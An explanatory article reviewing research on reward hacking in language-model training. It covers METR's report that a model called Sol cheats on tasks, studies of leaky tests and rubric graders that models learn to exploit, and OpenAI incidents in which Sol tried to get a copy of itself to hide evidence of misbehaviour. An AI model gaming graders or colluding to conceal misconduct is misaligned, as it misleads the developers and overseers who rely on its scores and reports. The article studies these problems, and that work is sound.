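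The real data made this worse because, once METR left out the cheating runs, several of the long tasks most informative about Sol's limits had no data. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. When cheating counted as success, Sol did so well on the longest tasks that the curve reached 50% only at much greater task lengths. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the 270-hour figure is mostly extrapolation.

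Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method, and it gives a reasonable estimate of what Sol completes within the rules. It can understate Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly without the shortcut. Excluding the runs with cheating avoids assuming that Sol would have failed them, but it treats the remaining runs as typical, which they may not be if Sol cheats mainly when it is stuck. All three figures also depend on detecting the cheating. METR searches for it with language models and keywords, and people check the suspicious runs, but any cheating run that is missed still counts as a success.

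METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The lowest figure fits this view, since Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post because METR had used confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

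### Where the cheating may come from

Training on automatically graded tasks could teach a model to cheat, because the reward is the same whether the model solves a task or exploits its grader. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard programming task under GRPO. Seven fail, and the eighth passes by exploiting a fault in the tests. The mean reward is 0.125, so the exploit's reward is 0.875 above the mean and training makes the exploit more likely. If the task were easy and the other seven attempts had solved it, all eight rewards would be equal and training would not reinforce the exploit. Training would therefore encourage cheating most on tasks that the model can rarely solve.

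This is an example of reward hacking. In 2025, before it tested Sol, METR suggested that improving models against automatic scores might amplify such behaviour, but it did not test the idea. METR documents Sol's cheating but does not trace it to any stage of training. To confirm the explanation, researchers would need to know whether Sol's training tasks had exploitable graders and whether exploiting them earned reward. They could also compare copies of one model trained with sound and leaky test suites, as others have done with different models.

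METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats, so the rate it observed is not a fixed property of Sol. Cheating depends on opportunity as well. In METR's 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the human developer's solution on GitHub in several runs, and METR excluded those runs. An agent without access to GitHub could not have done this, whatever its training had encouraged.

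Developers can detect cheating during training and give it no reward, but this makes the detector part of the grader. A fall in detected cheating could then mean that the model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was open enough for OpenAI to notice and report, and that OpenAI had chosen not to train against the model's written reasoning, since doing so might have taught Sol to conceal its intentions. METR would worry more about a future model that appeared to misbehave much less. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR already included some in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

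## Training with one grader and scoring with another

METR's maintainers found faults in patches that had passed their tests, but they could not tell whether training had made such faults more common. A researcher who controls the training can measure this directly. The model trains on rewards from one grader, A, while a stricter grader, B, scores the same outputs without affecting the training. At any point in training, the inflation is

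gap = s_A − s_B

where s_A and s_B are the average scores from the two graders.

The change in s_A equals the change in s_B plus the change in the gap between them. Suppose s_A rises from 64% to 80%. If s_B rises from 60% to 78%, the gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2 and the model has improved. If s_B stays at 60%, the gap has grown to 20 points, and the whole increase in s_A comes from outputs that A wrongly accepts. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper reports only s_A.

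A gap of zero doesn't prove that A is accurate, because solutions it wrongly accepts can cancel out those it wrongly rejects. Counting the outputs on which the graders disagree is therefore also useful.

### Padding the list of reasons

The comparison is cleanest when B makes no mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) achieves this with a task small enough to compute completely. A set of rules allows or blocks an action, such as an AI agent's use of a tool, based on ten features, including the user's role and the target domain. The model states the decision and which features led to it. A program can check all 124,416 combinations of feature values and find the smallest sets of features that determine each decision.

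The exact grader's score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for a wrong decision or an overlong answer. Precision P is the share of cited features that matter, and recall R is the share of needed features that the model cites. A weakened grader checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision. If three features settle it, a model that cites only those three gets full marks from both graders. Adding five irrelevant features leaves the weakened grader's score unchanged but lowers precision to 3/8 and the exact score to about 0.55.

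Arunkumar and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps and tested it on 96 held-out episodes. Training on the weakened grader lowered the model's exact score from 0.731 to 0.667, while its score under the weakened grader reached 0.940. The model had learned to pad its explanations, and the average number of features it cited rose from 6.0 to 7.5 during training. When they trained the same starting model on the exact reward instead, its exact score rose to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another. The model could therefore improve at this task, and the weakened grader prevented it from doing so.

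The size of the effect is less certain. In ten further runs with different software and several changes of model and settings, training on the weakened grader always gave a lower exact score than training on the exact reward, and in seven runs the difference was more than two standard errors. But the differences ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the discrepancy, but none accounted for it.

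### Rewards from a rubric

Most tasks have no exact grader, so B is fallible too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied medical and science questions that come with rubrics, lists of weighted criteria such as facts that an answer should mention. A language model checks the answer against each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five passes through the training questions. Grader A was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, both from OpenAI. Grader B was a panel of three leading models from different companies, which applied the same rubrics.

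With the weak grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by GPT-4o-mini that all three panel members rejected. This share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

The divergence also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450. Its reward kept rising during the decline, so the reward alone would not have shown when to stop training. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the final checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the peak might come earlier or later in another run.

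### Leaky tests that did little harm

The gap doesn't always grow. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) preregistered the main analyses and success criteria for an experiment using MBPP, a collection of basic Python exercises with about three tests each. Like some of the SWE-bench Pro tests that OpenAI audited, these tests check too little. An extension, MBPP+, adds about 105 tests per exercise.

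Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises, using the original tests as the reward in one condition and the extra tests in the other. Each condition had five runs of 400 steps, with matching seeds and the same compute. Zhang then used the extra tests to score all the models on 292 held-out problems.

In the runs that used the original tests, about 15% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, with no detectable trend over training (14.5% in the first quarter and 15.2% in the last). The average training reward was 8.37 points higher than in the other condition, but the held-out score was only 0.20 points lower. The upper confidence limit on that loss was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. Models in both conditions improved by 2 to 3 points on the held-out MBPP exercises. The original tests therefore inflated the reward considerably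 but made little difference to what the models learned.

The way GRPO compares attempts helps explain this. Suppose eight attempts at an exercise include three correct programs, one wrong program that passes and four that fail. The mean reward is 0.5, so the wrong program and the three correct ones all have an advantage of 0.5. Training makes the wrong program more likely, but no more so than the correct ones. It favours only wrong programs when every passing program in the group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so Zhang suggests that training mostly selected existing errors rather than teaching new ones.

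Two other small models showed no growth in the share of false positives over 400 steps, or in fresh runs of 800 steps. For one of the two, the 800-step test could easily have missed a rise of about four points. None of the three models had more than about 1.5 billion parameters, so larger models or longer training could give a different result.

### The case for cheap graders

If training can tolerate an imperfect test suite, developers may not need expensive graders. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) argue this for rubric-based grading in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They screened 52 language models as graders and used 12 of them to train Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on HealthBench. They also trained the largest Qwen3 model on legal and finance questions. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then scored the trained models on held-out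 questions, so the reported scores never came from the grader that had supplied the reward.

A grader that agreed more closely with these three did not always produce a better model. On HealthBench, GPT-OSS-20B agreed with them more than xAI's Grok 4.20 did, yet the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.37 after training with GPT-OSS-20B and 0.46 after training with Grok. Google's inexpensive Gemma 4 26B produced a model that scored 0.45.

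Across the three subjects, models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average 0.010 below those trained with the best grader in each comparison, and achieved 95% of the available improvement. In a test of grading costs, grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. The average saving was 98.8%. An even cheaper choice of grader saved 99.7% and achieved 82% of the improvement on average, but only 46% on the mixed set of hard and ordinary HealthBench questions.

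Plesner and colleagues point out that a grader's agreement on single criteria may be a poor guide to its usefulness in training. The reward is a weighted sum of many criteria, and GRPO uses only the differences in reward between answers to the same question, so a grader can misjudge many criteria and still put the answers in roughly the right order.

Their evidence has limits, most of which they acknowledge. They chose Gemma after seeing the training results, so a developer with a new task would not know in advance which cheap grader to use. Some graders made models worse. The 1.7-billion-parameter model ended well below its starting score after training with LFM2 24B, and the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than with no training when it graded itself. They did not train any model with one of the three expensive graders, so they can't say how much better it would have done. They also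 did not run a dedicated test for reward hacking. The planned runs lasted about 100 steps, while Mahmoud and colleagues saw HealthBench performance fall only after step 200. Steps in the two studies are not equivalent, but longer runs might have revealed a similar decline.

### Random errors and recurring errors

These results conflict less than their titles suggest, because the graders made different kinds of errors. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers tested random ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP and, with probability p, reversed every test result for all eight attempts at an exercise. They made a new random draw each time the exercise came up. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage A, so the expected advantage is

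E[A′] = (1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

If p is 0.2, the average update still points in the right direction, at 60% of its usual strength. This calculation leaves out clipping and a penalty for badly formatted answers. Late in training, the models scored within 1 point of the error-free result at error rates up to 20%, and about 2 points below it at 30%. The confidence intervals allow larger losses, up to 2.9 points at a 20% error rate.

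A grader's errors don't average out if it makes the same mistake every time. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, a small language model judged whether programs would pass the tests, and the reward from this judge rose while the score from running the tests fell. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where an exact grader is easy to build. With accurate rewards, the models went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

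Random grading errors slowed training but hardly changed the final result. Recurring rejections of correct answers had much the same effect, because the models learned to avoid whatever caused them. For example, when the grader rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese.

Recurring false positives harmed training more. When the grader accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", training stalled at a mediocre level. The true success rate fell to nearly zero when the word was "python". A model can open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but "python" led the models to write code that nobody ran and then give an arbitrary number as the code's output.

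The grader's error rate before training didn't predict how much its errors would hurt the final results. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept answers close to the correct one, which also led to a plateau. Accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final results worse.

Zhang's false positives also recurred, since a wrong program that passes a test suite once will always pass it. But each gap in the tests was specific to one exercise, so no single trick would earn the reward on all of them. By contrast, padding an explanation, writing "python" or vaguely mentioning the right topic works on many tasks. This difference would explain why Zhang's models did not learn to exploit the tests, though none of these studies tested that explanation directly. Model size and length of training could also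 matter.

Enough random errors can still do harm. Arunkumar and colleagues trained on several other faulty graders, and the table below shows the final exact scores, which started at 0.731. Cells with two numbers show results from two runs.

| Fault in grader A | Exact score after 150 steps | Steps without a learning signal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
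| Misreads each feature at random 5% of the time | 0.821 | 0 |
| Misreads each feature at random 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 137 |

With an error rate of 15% per feature and ten features, the grader misreads at least one feature in about 80% of answers (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

By contrast, the grader with a missing rule gave scores 0.31 to 0.38 below the exact ones by the end of training, but the model improved about as much as with exact rewards. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change the advantages, so a grader can score far too low and still train the model well if it ranks the answers correctly. The gap measures how misleading a score is, not how much the grader harms training.

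### Steps that teach nothing

The last row of the table shows a practical drawback of rewarding only the outcome. The grader in that row gave 1 for the right decision, "allow" or "block", and ignored the reasons. The model almost always got the decision right, so its reward was soon 1.000. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight answers in the group earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from those steps. Anyone who saw only the reward would have concluded the model was perfect, but its exact score drifted from 0.731 to 0.714.

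If each of n answers earns the reward independently with probability q, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is the chance that each answer is right, the chance that eight answers include both right and wrong ones is 99% when q is 50%, but only 8% when q is 99% or 1%. A task that is too hard therefore wastes as many steps as one that is too easy. Each time, the model uses computing time to write all eight answers before anyone knows that they are useless for training.

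The exact reward left only 11 and 24 steps without a signal because it scored a good explanation differently from a slightly better one. Rewarding only the outcome loses those differences. Both rewards arrived once, at the end of each answer, so the timing of the reward was not the problem in this experiment.

Some training programs use dynamic sampling, which replaces groups in which every answer earned the same reward. This avoids updates with no learning signal, but generating the discarded answers still takes compute. It also wouldn't have taught this model to give better reasons, because a right decision earned the same reward whatever reasons the model gave.

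### Faults that both graders miss

A second grader reveals only the errors that it catches. Let p again be the true success rate, f the share of failures that fool A, and c the share of those that B catches. If neither grader rejects correct work and B accepts no failure that A rejects, then

gap = (1 − p) × f × c

Suppose a model solves 60% of its tasks, and grader A wrongly passes half of the failures. A's score is then 80%, which is 20 points too high. If grader B catches only a fifth of those false positives, its score is just 4 points lower than A's, and comparing the two leaves the other 16 points of inflation undetected.

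B can also be too strict, which makes the gap too large. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs from the main experiment that failed the extra tests, and could confirm that only 47.57% were wrong. In other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the exercise did not allow, or ran into time limits.

Two graders are especially likely to miss the same faults if they use the same criteria. In the rubric study, the panel of three judges compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong grader to answers from the original model. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight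 rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Replacing the grader could not have revealed this, since the problem was in the rubrics. The judgements without rubrics also came from language models, which may have their own biases.

Using a different model as the judge doesn't guarantee independence either. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. For example, both often gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion.

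In an exploratory follow-up, Zhang asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original tests. Given one of each, it would rate the correct program higher about 89% of the time if a small model had written them, but only 62% if it had written them itself. Guessing would give 50%. Another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, was not detectably better than DeepSeek at judging DeepSeek's programs. DeepSeek's lower score on its own programs may therefore be due to strong models' errors being hard for other strong models to spot, rather than to a bias towards its own work. Zhang tested only two strong models on one benchmark.

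B also loses its independence if its scores influence training. Egashira and colleagues used the exact grader for one training step in ten, which largely prevented the plateaus, though preventing the collapse with "python" required using it in every second step. Their exact grader made no errors for the model to exploit. A fallible B would add its own false positives to the training objective. Choosing the version of a model with the highest B score also favours those errors. A third grader would then have to provide the final score.
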